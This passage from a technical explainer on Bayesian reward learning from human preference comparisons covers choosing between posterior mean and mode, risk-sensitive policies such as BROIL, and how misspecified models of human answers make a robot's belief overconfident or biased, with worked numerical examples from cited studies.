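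Choi and Kim's simulations are stronger evidence. They compared the mean and the mode on grid worlds, using the same likelihood and the Gaussian prior from which they had drawn the true weights. Policies based on the mode had a smaller loss in all four settings with results for both, by 0.09 to 2.05.

The exact mean can't do worse on average if the true weights come from the prior and the demonstrations follow the likelihood. Chance may explain part of the result, since each figure averages only ten data sets. The expert also followed the best policy, while the likelihood assumed occasional errors, so the belief relied on a slightly wrong model of the expert. The sampling may have been inaccurate too. Choi and Kim report that it took much longer to converge than their search for the mode.

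The mode is useful when sampling would take too long, or when the reward isn't linear and the belief has separate peaks. In the corridor, using it would at least mean choosing a side of the pillar. But the mode depends only on where the belief is highest. In the example with four trips, the mode is the arrow at 90 degrees, which has only 35% of the probability. The robot therefore takes the detour and gets an expected reward of 0.809 instead of 0.906. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean for this reason, arguing that a mode is less representative when the belief has several peaks.

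In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques*, Cui and Niekum mention Choi and Kim's argument for using the mode, but they measure their own robot's progress by the policy for the mean rewards.

### Giving extra weight to bad cases

Maximising expected reward can justify a small risk of disaster. In one simulation by Javed and colleagues, a robot has to reach a goal and can take a short cut through grey terrain, such as grass that might hide mud or holes. Crossing the terrain changes the reward by +50 with probability 0.4, +40 with probability 0.3, 0 with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each. The average change is +5, so a robot that follows the mean takes the short cut.

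Whether a robot should act on the mean depends partly on what the reward numbers represent. People who choose between two visible trajectories never say what risk of a broken robot they would accept for a small gain. The response model infers the difference in reward between the trajectories from how consistently people answer, which may be a poor guide to how bad they would find a disaster.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, let a designer choose how cautious the robot should be. Their method, BROIL, selects the policy π that maximises

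λ × E[ψ(π)] + (1 − λ) × CVaR_α[ψ(π)]

where ψ(π) is how well the policy does under a sampled reward. CVaR, the conditional value at risk, is the average of ψ over the worst 1 − α share of the belief. With λ = 1, the robot follows the mean, and with λ = 0 it considers only the bad cases. In the example with four trips and α = 0.9, the robot switches from the slow trip to the brisk one when λ drops below about 0.81. It gives up 0.02 of expected reward and gains 0.09 in the worst 10% of cases.

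One of BROIL's test problems is a factory deciding when to replace worn parts. Leaving a machine alone usually costs little, but the cost has a long tail that grows as the machine ages. With 2,000 sampled reward functions and α = 0.99, the policy optimized for the mean reward never replaced anything. The policy with λ = 0 always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Policies between these two gave up a little expected reward for much more protection against high costs. But with these settings, the worst 1% consists of only 20 samples, so the cautious part of the calculation rests on little data.

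The designer also has to decide what counts as a bad case. In another test, the demonstrator crossed white cells and avoided red ones, but the policy for the mean took a shortcut through red. When ψ was the policy's total reward, even the policy for λ = 0 crossed one red cell, because in some samples white cells had rewards nearly as low as red ones, so a longer path only lowered the total. When ψ was the policy's total minus the demonstrator's, the policy for λ = 0 avoided red altogether. Subtracting the demonstrator's total shifts the totals in each sample by a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best for the mean but changes which samples count as the worst.

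Javed and colleagues extended the method to continuous movement and tested it on beliefs learned from preferences. In one test, a robot arm learned from five comparisons in which it never entered one region of the table. The sampled weights on that region ranged from −1 to +1, and their mean was positive. The answers contained no information about the region, so with a symmetric prior the exact mean would be zero. The positive sign was probably an accident of sampling. But an arm trained on the mean reward spent an average of 13.5 of its 200 steps there. The cautious version, with λ = 0.15, spent 1.7 steps there and stayed at the target slightly longer. The results varied a lot between episodes, and there were only three training runs.

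Another test makes the mean look worse than it is. A robot meant to collect rubbish learned from three comparisons, and the mean reward gave about equal weight to picking up a piece and to spending a step in the white area where the rubbish lay. The robot trained on the mean collected 1.6 pieces per episode, compared with 8.4 for the cautious version at its best setting of λ. But the mean also rewarded collecting rubbish, so a perfect planner would have collected it while staying in the white area. Some of the gap therefore probably arose because training led the robot to take the easy reward of staying there without learning to collect more rubbish.

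Caution makes most sense when a mistake would be severe or irreversible. Brown and colleagues contrast a car that meets an unfamiliar object in the road with a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, while the vacuum cleaner can probably carry on. A robot that considers only the worst case can be useless, like a car that never merges onto a busy motorway. Changing λ doesn't help if none of the samples includes the disaster.

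### Acting on one random sample

A robot that will get more feedback can have a reason to act in a way that isn't best under its current mean. *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Novoseller, Sui and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that draws two independent samples of the reward in every round. It works out the best policy for each sample, runs both policies, and asks the user which result they prefer. The method also has to learn how the environment responds to actions, and it samples that model too.

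The robot selects each policy with a probability equal to the probability, under the belief, that the policy is the best one. It therefore tries a variety of behaviours while the belief is broad and explores less as the belief narrows, without anyone having to switch exploration off. If both policies came from the mean, the user would see two runs of the same policy, and the answer would contain little or no information about the reward.

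Exploring lowers the expected reward of the current trip. In the example with four trips, a robot that acts on a random sample dashes past people 15% of the time, and its expected reward is 0.792, which is 0.114 less than the slow trip's. Knowing w exactly would add only 0.085 per trip, so exploring is worthwhile only if it teaches the robot something it can use on many later trips. Novoseller and colleagues prove that the average shortfall per step approaches zero over a long enough run if their model of the user and the environment is correct.

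For a single trip with no feedback afterwards, using the mean is better than sampling. Sampling suits tasks that the robot repeats often and where a bad attempt does little harm. A robot can also learn by asking questions about simulated trajectories, without carrying out the bad ones.

### Judging an estimate by the behaviour it produces

An error in the weights matters only if it changes what the robot does. Among the four trips, the slow one is best for any direction between 56.3 and 77.5 degrees. If the true direction is 67.5 degrees, estimates of 57 and 78 degrees are both off by 10.5 degrees. The robot still chooses the slow trip with the estimate of 57, but with 78 it chooses the detour and gets 0.08 less reward.

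The same thing happened in Choi and Kim's grid worlds when they used a uniform prior. The mean was closer to the true weights than the mode in all four settings with results for both, but the policies computed from the mean did worse in three of them. In their car-racing task, the two estimates differed by no more than 0.04 in any weight, yet the car took 33 steps on average to reach the goal when following the mean and 25 when following the mode. The expert took 20. The mean gave slightly more weight to high speed relative to the goal, which was enough to keep the car driving around for longer.

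The robot's remaining uncertainty about the weights can be just as misleading about how well its policy will perform. In a small grid world, Cui and Niekum tracked the entropy of the belief, a measure of its spread, along with the loss of the policy for the mean rewards. Between the first and second rounds of questions, entropy fell from 232 to 160, but the loss fell only from 32% to 28%. Between the third and fourth, entropy barely changed, from 151.7 to 150.4, while the loss dropped from 24% to zero.

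Ellis and colleagues therefore propose comparing rewards by their consequences. One measure is how well one reward predicts the answers that a person with the other reward would give. Another is how similarly the two rewards rank a set of trajectories. A third, the EPIC distance, is zero when two rewards differ only in ways that can't change the best policy. For the first two, the questions and trajectories should come from the place where the robot will work, because a weight on a feature that never varies there can be completely wrong without doing harm, and a weight that was irrelevant during training may be crucial there.

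Ellis and colleagues warn that when a learned reward is tested by training a policy on it, a poor result can come from a failure in the training, as may have happened with the rubbish-collecting robot. Comparing the rewards directly avoids that problem, but the result depends on which trajectories the tester includes.

A real person's true reward isn't available for any of these comparisons, so researchers have to ask the person. Bıyık and colleagues learned two sets of weights for each of 15 participants, using a different method of choosing questions for each set. In two simulated tasks, they showed participants the best trajectory for each set and asked which fitted their preferences better. Participants significantly preferred the trajectories based on weights learned from questions chosen to gain the most information. Their ratings only compare the two trajectories with each other, so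 both could still be far from what a participant wanted.

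## Why a wrong response model makes the belief too sure

A robot that follows the mean of its belief gets the best expected reward only if each candidate set of weights has the probability that the answers justify. Bayes' rule gives those probabilities when the prior and the response model are right. When people answer differently from what the model assumes, the belief can quickly concentrate on the wrong weights, and the samples will still look normal.

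### Calibration and overconfidence

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* explains calibration with weather forecasts. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. Similarly, well-calibrated 75% intervals for tomorrow's highest temperature contain the actual temperature three times out of four.

We could collect all the statements, across many people, to which the robot assigns probability 0.9, such as "this person cares more about clearance than speed". The robot's beliefs are calibrated if 90% of those statements are true, overconfident if fewer are, and underconfident if more are.

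A belief can be calibrated without being useful. Dawid points out that a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is calibrated. A robot that ignores every answer and keeps its prior is also calibrated, provided the prior matches the population.

If the prior and the response model are both right, a Bayesian belief is calibrated. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, in the documentation for the statistical software Stan, explains why. If we draw a person's weights from the prior and generate their answers from the response model, then, given those answers, the true weights have the same distribution as a sample from the posterior. A 90% interval therefore contains them 90% of the time. That rate is an average over people drawn from the prior, so for one person with unusual weights, the intervals may contain the true weights less often until there are many answers.

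Dawid also proves that anyone who forecasts one event at a time and updates by Bayes' rule must assign probability 1 to being well calibrated in the long run, and no record of past failures can change that. A robot's belief therefore makes no allowance for a wrong response model unless the designer has included alternative models among the candidates.

### The argument that enough answers lead to the truth

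It is tempting to think that early mistakes will wash out as answers accumulate. There is a good argument for this, but it needs five premises:

1. The prior gives some probability to the true weights and to weights near them.
2. The response model gives the right probability for every answer.
3. The answers are independent, given the weights.
4. The person's values stay the same.
5. The questions tell the candidates apart, so no other weights predict the same answers to all of them.

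Each answer multiplies the odds of the true weights over any other candidate by a ratio of two likelihoods, so it adds the logarithm of that ratio to the log odds. Some answers favour the wrong candidate, but the average addition is positive whenever the two candidates give the answers different probabilities. After n answers, the expected total is proportional to n, while its random variation grows only with √n. For a person at 45 degrees who keeps answering the two-room question with β = 1, each answer adds an average of 0.14 to the log odds of the true weights over the arrow at 67.5 degrees. After 100 answers, the typical odds are about a million to one in favour of the true weights.

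More generally, Dawid states that, under weak conditions, the posterior converges to the truth and the forecasts become calibrated if the true distribution of the data belongs to the model, the prior covers the whole model, and the data can identify the parameters.

Now suppose the prior excludes the truth. For example, none of the five arrows matches a person at 135 degrees, who would like the robot to go slowly for its own sake. This person picks the detour in the two-room question 94% of the time, while the nearest arrow, at 90 degrees, predicts 88%. If the person picks the detour 94 times in 100, the belief puts more than 99.99% of its probability on that arrow, so the robot is almost certain that the person doesn't mind speed. Statisticians guard against this with Cromwell's rule, the principle of never giving probability zero to anything possible.

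If the person's values change, the belief can settle on values they never held, as it did after ten answers of B and ten of A. These changes can be quick or temporary. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day comes, some of them take the $100. A model that discounts rewards by the same proportion for each day of waiting has to treat one of those choices as an error.

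Uninformative questions do less harm than a wrong response model. If every question varies only speed, the belief about clearance stays about as wide as the prior, which accurately reflects what the robot knows. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, assume that their data identify the reward so that they can study the effect of a wrong human model separately.

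It is harder to notice mistaken assumptions about how reliably people answer, what kinds of errors they make, or whether those errors are independent. In the next three examples, the robot makes such assumptions but does all the arithmetic correctly.

### Case 1: the wrong noise level

Suppose the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the person prefers the dash or that they prefer the detour. It starts with even odds and asks the person ten times. The response model gives each answer a 0.9 probability of being right, but this person is distracted, and only 60% of their answers are right. In the softmax model with a reward gap of 1, this means setting β to 2.2 when it should be 0.41.

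Each answer for the detour multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and each answer for the dash divides them by 9. A 6-to-4 split leaves two answers that don't cancel, so the odds are 81 to 1 and the robot assigns a probability of 98.8% to the option most answers favor. The correct factor is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 per answer, which gives odds of 2.25 to 1 and a probability of 69.2%.

| Split in ten answers | Robot's belief in the majority | Correct belief | Share of sessions |
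|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 5 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 to 4 | 98.8% | 69.2% | 36% |
| 7 to 3 | 99.98% | 83.5% | 26% |
| 8 to 2 | 99.9998% | 91.9% | 13% |

The remaining 5% of sessions are more lopsided. Every session without a tie ends with a belief of at least 98.8% in one hypothesis, and about 21% of those beliefs are false. If the beliefs were calibrated, at most 1.2% of them would be false.

The wrong noise level multiplies the log odds by 5.4, as if the person had given every answer 5.4 times, so the same hypothesis still comes out ahead. More answers therefore still lead to the right hypothesis in this case. With 100 answers, only about one session in 60 ends with a majority for the wrong one. But the stated odds grow even faster, and typically reach about 10¹⁹ to 1.

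If the response model underestimates how often the person answers correctly, the belief is not sure enough. For example, if the model sets the person's accuracy at 60% when it is really 90%, a 9-to-1 split in the answers gives a belief of 96%, or odds of about 26 to one. The correct odds are about 43 million to one.

A continuous belief can partly correct for this kind of error if the length of w may be anything up to 1. Suppose the designer sets β to 5 for a person whose weights have length 1 and whose β is 1. A w of length 0.2 in the right direction then gives the correct probability for every answer, and with enough answers the belief will concentrate near it. But a uniform prior gives lengths up to 0.2 a probability of only 4% with two features and 0.006% with six, so the belief can still be too sure about the direction early on. This correction is impossible if the length is fixed at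 1.

### Case 2: the wrong shape

Sometimes no value of β makes the softmax model match how a person answers. Suppose a person has weights of 1 on clearance and 0.25 on speed, so they would give up one unit of clearance for four units of speed. They follow the softmax model with β = 1 most of the time, but on a random 10% of questions they aren't paying attention and pick either option with equal probability. The robot's model doesn't include these lapses, and its prior allows a weight vector of any length.

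The robot asks about trips through four rooms. Some questions vary only clearance and others vary only speed, always with a difference of 4 between the options. In the clearance questions, the softmax model predicts that this person will pick the worse option 1.8% of the time, but with the lapses they pick it 6.6% of the time. The robot's model can fit that many errors only with a smaller weight on clearance. The weight that predicts exactly 6.6% errors is ln(0.934/0.066)/4 = 0.66.

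The same calculation for speed gives 0.22 instead of 0.25. The error is much smaller because the person already gave the "wrong" answer to those questions often, and lapses added few more. The 4-to-1 trade-off is therefore estimated as 3 to 1. A robot that acts on these weights will give up a unit of clearance to gain 3.5 units of speed, which this person would consider a bad deal.

More answers make this worse, because the belief narrows around 0.66:

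| Clearance questions answered | Typical spread of the belief about the clearance weight | Distance from 0.66 to the truth, in spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 3.4 |
| 400 | 0.05 | 6.7 |
| 1,600 | 0.025 | 13.5 |

The learned trade-off also depends on the questions. With a difference of 1 instead of 4, the robot learns weights of 0.89 and 0.22, which is nearly the right ratio. With a difference of 8, it learns 0.37 and 0.21. Someone who guesses on 10% of questions is right at most 95% of the time, so the robot can't learn a reward gap above ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94, however large the real gap is. Easy questions therefore distort the learned trade-off most here.

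Psychologists who measure perception have known about this for decades. They fit similar curves to people's judgements of, say, whether a faint pattern appeared on a screen. Wichmann and Hill's *The psychometric function I* gives an example with six blocks of 50 trials. The observer makes no errors in the easiest block until the last trial, when they blink, guess and get it wrong. If the fitted curve doesn't allow for lapses, that one trial cuts its slope from 1.045 to 0.560. If it does, the slope is 1.062. In their simulations, the bias depended heavily on which stimuli the experimenter had chosen.

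*Psychophysical measurements in children* notes that a lapse, an answer given without attention, looks like any other wrong answer, and that lapses can be detected only from the ceiling on performance. Choosing each question based on earlier answers may make the problem worse. In *Psychophysics with children*, lapses biased the estimates of QUEST, which chooses questions this way, more than they biased a curve fitted to the answers afterwards, even when that curve also ignored lapses.

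Random lapses are a mild departure from the model because they don't favour either option, but many human errors do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, consider someone who goes to a donut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model that treats all errors as random noise infers that the person prefers donuts. Their own model allows for temptation by nearby rewards and gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café but gave in when the route passed the donut shop. Every further visit of this kind would make the noise-only model more certain that the person prefers donuts. This example uses observed behaviour rather than answers to questions, but a robot that asks people which trip they would take now could make the same mistake.

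The bias can also take forms a designer might not look for. In simulations for *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), when people departed from the assumed response rule, their learned weights shifted in systematic directions, for instance towards whatever already mattered most to them.

Leaving the response model completely open doesn't solve the problem. Shah and colleagues repeat a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that any reward can explain any behaviour if there are no limits on how the person turns rewards into actions. Even unlimited data can't distinguish someone who skilfully pursues a goal from someone who has the opposite goal and gets every choice backwards, so some assumption about how people answer has to come from outside the answers.

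### Case 3: errors that several answers share

Suppose each answer is right 80% of the time, and the model uses the same figure. The person picks the detour in four questions in a row. Each answer multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the robot goes from even odds to 4⁴ = 256 to 1, or a 99.6% probability, that the person prefers the detour.

But suppose all the errors come from one in five people misreading the instructions and thinking the buttons mean "reject" instead of "choose". Those people get all four answers backwards, and everyone else gets all four right. The last three answers then add no evidence to the first, and the correct odds are still 4 to 1. The robot's 99.6% belief is false in 20% of sessions, about fifty times as often as 99.6% implies. Ten more answers would raise the robot's odds to 268 million to one without making it right any more often.

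Real answers are more likely to share some of their errors than all of them. If every pair of answers has a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, twenty answers are worth about four, and no number of answers is ever worth more than five. It isn't hard to think of shared causes. A camera angle can make the robot look further from people than it is, and in the driving study by Dandekar and colleagues, the crash video could have coloured all 15 of a participant's answers.

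An overall calibration check can miss this. Dawid considers a forecaster who treats a series of yes-or-no events as independent and predicts the next one from the frequency so far. Suppose a person answers A half the time overall, but repeats their previous answer 80% of the time. The forecast settles at 50%, which is perfectly calibrated over all questions but too low for questions that follow an A, where the person answers A 80% of the time. Someone would find this error only if they suspected it and checked those questions separately.

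### The belief gathers at the closest wrong model

A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters gives the true distribution of the data. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, contrasts this with a poor choice of prior, whose influence fades as data accumulate. More data generally can't correct a misspecified model.

The argument about growing log odds still works when the model is wrong, but it leads somewhere else. Let p be the real probability that the person picks A in some question, and m(w) the probability according to the response model with weights w. The mismatch between them is

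D(w) = p ln(p / m(w)) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − m(w)))

averaged over the questions that the robot asks. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It is zero if the two probabilities agree in every question, and positive otherwise. For any two candidates, the log odds in favour of the one with the smaller D grow on average by the difference between the two values with each answer. The belief therefore gathers at the candidate with the smallest D, whether or not that D is anywhere near zero.

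For the person at 135 degrees, the mismatch is 0.023 for the arrow at 90 degrees and 0.137 for the one at 67.5 degrees. After 100 answers, this difference of 0.114 typically produces odds of about 86,000 to 1 in favor of the arrow at 90 degrees. Bayes' rule only compares candidates with each other. If they all predict the answers badly, the final probabilities don't show it, because dividing by the total makes them add up to 1 anyway.

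*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, the belief ends up confined to a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the prior and the real distribution of the data. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to models with infinitely many parameters. In both cases, the belief settles only on candidates that the prior allows.

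The set may contain more than one candidate, and Berk gives an example in which the belief never settles. Something similar happens if a designer assumes that every user is one of two types, at 22.5 or 67.5 degrees, and the actual user is at 45. Both types are equally wrong. Each answer to the two-room question is equally likely to multiply or divide the odds by 2.95, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 answers, there is a 76% chance that the belief puts at least 98.7% probability on one of the types. After 10,000 answers, the chance is 98%. The robot is nearly always almost certain of one type, but the type it favors changes from time to time.

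This can't happen with the softmax model, a fixed β and continuous weights if the questions vary every feature independently, because D then has a single lowest point. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews the general conditions for such convergence. These conditions can fail for some large families of models, and the belief may then move towards a blend of several models instead of the single closest one.

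The "closest" parameters are the ones that best predict the answers, which may have little to do with what we wanted to learn. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) warns that these parameters may not be meaningful, particularly when the data contain outliers. Outliers matter because D goes to infinity as m(w) approaches zero for an answer that people do sometimes give. A few blunders on easy questions can therefore outweigh a good fit everywhere else.

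With the lapses, D is exactly zero at the wrong weights. Weights of 0.66 and 0.22 predict the right frequency of errors in both kinds of question, so a further check would reveal a problem only if it used a different kind of question. For example, if one option has 4 more units of clearance and the other has 4 more units of speed, the learned weights predict that the person will choose clearance 85% of the time, but the person actually chooses it 91% of the time.

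Because D is an average over the questions asked, changing the mix of questions changes which model is closest. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a language model on people's choices without first learning a separate reward. In the example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, but the model can express only rewards of the form (α, −α, 0). If nearly all the questions compare the first response with the third, the best fit is close to α = 1, which ranks the second response last even though it is the best. If all three pairs come up equally often, α is about −0.43 and the second response ranks first. The error comes only from the reward model, since the people in this example follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly and there are infinitely many answers.

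A robot that picks its own questions uses its current belief to choose them, and its choices affect how that belief changes. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, study learners whose actions affect the data they see. They note that such learners' behaviour sometimes never converges.

### The belief can have the wrong width

Even when the belief has gathered at the closest weights, w\*, its spread can be wrong. The spread should match how far the estimate would typically land from w\* if we repeated the whole session with new answers. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that in general it doesn't when the response model is wrong.

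Write y = 1 if the person picks A and y = 0 if they pick B, let m be the predicted probability of A at w\*, and let x be the feature difference ΔΦ. For the softmax model with β = 1, define two matrices:

H = average of m(1 − m) xxᵀ

J = average of (y − m)² xxᵀ

H measures how large the squared surprises should be according to the model, and J measures how large they really are. After many independent answers, the belief is close to a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹/n. The estimate itself varies from session to session with covariance

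H⁻¹ J H⁻¹ / n

This is the sandwich formula, with J in the middle. If the model is right, J equals H and the two covariances are equal. If the actual prediction errors are larger than the model implies, the belief is too narrow.

Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate this with a simple model where measurements scatter around an unknown mean. The model assumes a variance of 1, but the true variance is σ². The belief's interval should widen in proportion to σ, but its width stays the same. With σ = 2, a 95% interval is half as wide as it should be and contains the true mean only 67% of the time. Counting every answer four times, as the robot did with the shared misreading, also makes the belief's variance a quarter of what it should be. With σ below 1, the interval is too wide, and *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) also finds that intervals from a wrong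 model can be too wide or too narrow. So a wrong model doesn't always make the belief too sure, but missing sources of error and correlated answers both tend to.

A correct width is little help when the interval is centred on the wrong value. With the lapses, m equals the real probability in every question asked, so J equals H and the sandwich formula gives the same spread of 0.10 as the ordinary belief. That spread correctly describes the uncertainty about the closest parameter, 0.66, but the person's actual weight is 1. Bochkina observes that researchers usually assume the closest parameter is the one they want. That may be true for someone predicting answers, but a robot that has to act on a person's values needs the values themselves.

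### Why more samples cannot help

Drawing more samples gives the robot a more accurate estimate of its posterior, but it doesn't correct a posterior that comes from the wrong response model. In the example with lapses, after 100 clearance questions, the average of 100 independent samples misses the posterior mean by about 0.01, and the average of 10,000 misses it by about 0.001. The posterior mean is still about 0.34 away from the person's true weight, however many samples the robot draws.

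More samples help when the set is missing something the model allows, such as a person at 80 degrees. But no sample of w can represent a person who guesses on 10% of questions, because w has no component for guessing.

The usual diagnostics don't detect the problem either. The chains agree, R-hat is close to 1 and the effective sample size is large, because the sampler is drawing correctly from the posterior that the wrong model defines. Even the coverage test that Shen and colleagues ran would show good coverage in all three cases, because its simulated people never lapse, misread the buttons or answer less reliably than the model assumes.

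## What experiments with wrong response models have found

Most researchers who study wrong response models have simulated the person, because nobody knows a real person's true weights. They pick a reward, generate behaviour from it with one model of how people act, infer the reward with another, and compare the inferred reward with the one they picked.

Most of this evidence comes from demonstrations, and only part of it applies to comparisons. People comparing two finished trajectories only have to judge them, but people demonstrating a task have to plan and control the robot. A model of demonstrations can therefore be wrong about their foresight, skill or understanding of how the robot moves.

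### Overrating and underrating the person

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied how a wrong β affects learning from comparisons, demonstrations and emergency stops. In an emergency stop, the person sees the robot's plan and picks the point where it should halt. The reward depended on the colours of the cells a robot crossed in a small grid world. Each simulated person followed the softmax model and gave five pieces of feedback, all of one kind. The robot then updated an exact belief over 1,000 candidate rewards and acted on the mean reward.

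One robot used β = 1, another used the true β, and a third used an estimate of β from 20 practice responses about known rewards. When people were much noisier than β = 1 implies, the first robot lost far more reward than the other two with all three kinds of feedback. When people were more reliable than β = 1 implies, using β = 1 did much less harm.

A high β makes each mistake count for more. Suppose a person who cares only about clearance picks the dash by accident in the two-room question. That mistake multiplies the odds of the arrow at 0 degrees over the arrow at 90 degrees by 7.4 with β = 1, and by about 22,000 with β = 5. With only five answers, there is little chance to correct such an error.

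Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer without a good estimate of β should guess too low rather than too high. They prove that if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the robot assumes. But this includes β = 0, where every reward fits equally well and the robot learns nothing. If β is set too low, the robot therefore needs more answers.

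In a user study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five assigned rewards. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately hard to handle. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, but it made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. That is encouraging for preference questions, but the participants were applying assigned rewards, and people who have to work out what they want may be less consistent.

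### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

No value of β describes a person who consistently errs in one direction. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated demonstrations by people with several such biases, including short-sighted planning, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Their main test used 20 randomly generated decision problems, each with ten states, two actions and 64 candidate rewards. The robot updated its belief exactly, without sampling error.

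The belief's score was its log loss, minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. With 64 equally likely candidates, the log loss is 4.16 before any evidence. When the robot had the right model of each bias, the bias often did no harm, and all but one of the kinds of irrationality tested had some strength at which the robot learned more than it did from a perfectly rational person. But when the robot treated everyone as noisily rational with β = 10, the log loss rose by much more than it varied between biases, and in some cases the robot would have done better to keep its prior.

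In one grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to consider a distant one. A robot that assumes ordinary noise infers that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one.

A log loss worse than the prior's is evidence of overconfidence, because a belief computed with the right model can't do worse than the prior on average. The robot may still have been right in most cases. If the belief gave the true reward a probability of 10⁻²⁰ in just one case out of ten, that case would add 4.6 to the average log loss.

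A simulated driving task shows how a bias can make behaviour more informative about the reward. There were four equally likely rewards, so the log loss started at 1.386. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so a robot with the right model of them only reduced the loss to 1.383. Drivers who planned three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. Their behaviour reduced the log loss to 0.690, which corresponds to a probability of about one half for the true reward.

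An imperfect model of the person's bias can still help the robot. In many cases, Chan and colleagues got much better results by assuming the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than by using the noisy-rational model. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also worked better than ignoring short-sightedness.

Estimating β is a cruder remedy. When Ghosal and colleagues simulated biased demonstrations, an estimated β helped with short-sighted people and with people who cared mostly about the most intense moment of a trip, but not with optimists. Even where it helped, the robot often did much worse than it did with the right model. A lower β makes the robot give less weight to the demonstrations, but it doesn't indicate which way they are biased.

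### People who are still learning

A person who is new to a task may act differently on the tenth attempt than on the first, even if their values haven't changed. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who learned a grid world by trial and error while giving demonstrations in it. There were 25 candidate rewards, so the true one started with a probability of 4%.

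After 181 demonstrations from learners, a robot that treated them as if they had a settled way of acting gave the true reward a probability of only slightly more than 4%, averaged over 150 runs. With that much data, the robot's belief had presumably become narrow, so in most runs it must have settled on a wrong reward. Treating people with a settled way of acting as learners worked about as badly.

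The robot did better even with a rough model of how people learn. In one set of simulations, a number λ between 0 and 1 governed how people updated their estimates of what each action was worth. When the true λ was 0.5, the robot gave the true reward at least 20% probability as long as it assumed a λ between 0 and 0.8.

Learners can also reveal preferences that experts don't. Suppose someone has two buttons, and each is equally likely to produce an apple or a banana. An expert has no reason to favour either button, so their choices don't reveal which fruit they like. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again probably likes apples. The robot can use this only if it models the person as still learning.

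*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that if the robot assumes only that the learner's average shortfall eventually goes to zero, then in general it can learn the learner's preferred action in each state but nothing about how the learner ranks the other actions. To learn that ranking, the robot needs a further assumption about how often the learner takes worse actions, such as the one in the softmax model.

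Giles and Chan found that treating people who were still learning as if they had finished learning did the most harm in the earliest demonstrations. This supports the common practice of letting people try a task before recording them. The same problem could affect comparisons, since people who rank behaviours may misread the instructions at first and understand them better after a few examples.

### Wrong assumptions about the options

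What a choice shows about someone's values depends on what else they could have chosen. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because they didn't notice the cheaper one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets infers that they like flashy packaging.

The experiments used simulated demonstrations in four grid worlds with lava, where reaching the goal was worth 2 points. The simulated person picked the best path from one set of options, while the robot assumed the person was choosing from a different set. The experiments covered 24 cases for each kind of mistake and measured how much reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real options. A negative loss means the mistake helped.

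| Options the robot assumed | Was the best path open to the person? | Average loss | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some real options missing | yes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Extra options added | yes | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Some missing, some added | yes | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| Extra options added | no | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| Some missing, some added | no | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake, so the wrong belief usually led to behaviour that was just as good. In the last row, one case with a loss of 24.7 accounts for half of the total. The worst results occur when the person's path is the worst of all the options the robot considers. Suppose the person can choose only between two bad paths and takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot compares that path only with shorter paths with less lava, which the person couldn't take, it infers that the person prefers long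 paths through lava.

The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the real options with the assumed ones reverses the sign of the loss, as long as the person would pick the same path from either set. If mistakes in both directions are equally likely, their losses cancel on average. This doesn't show that the mistakes are harmless, since a designer's actual mistakes may well lean one way.

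Freedman and colleagues also compared the width of the two beliefs and report that the robot was too sure when it left out real options and not sure enough when it added extra ones. This is surprising because a choice from a longer list usually carries more information. For example, a robot that thought the person had only one option would learn nothing from seeing them take it.

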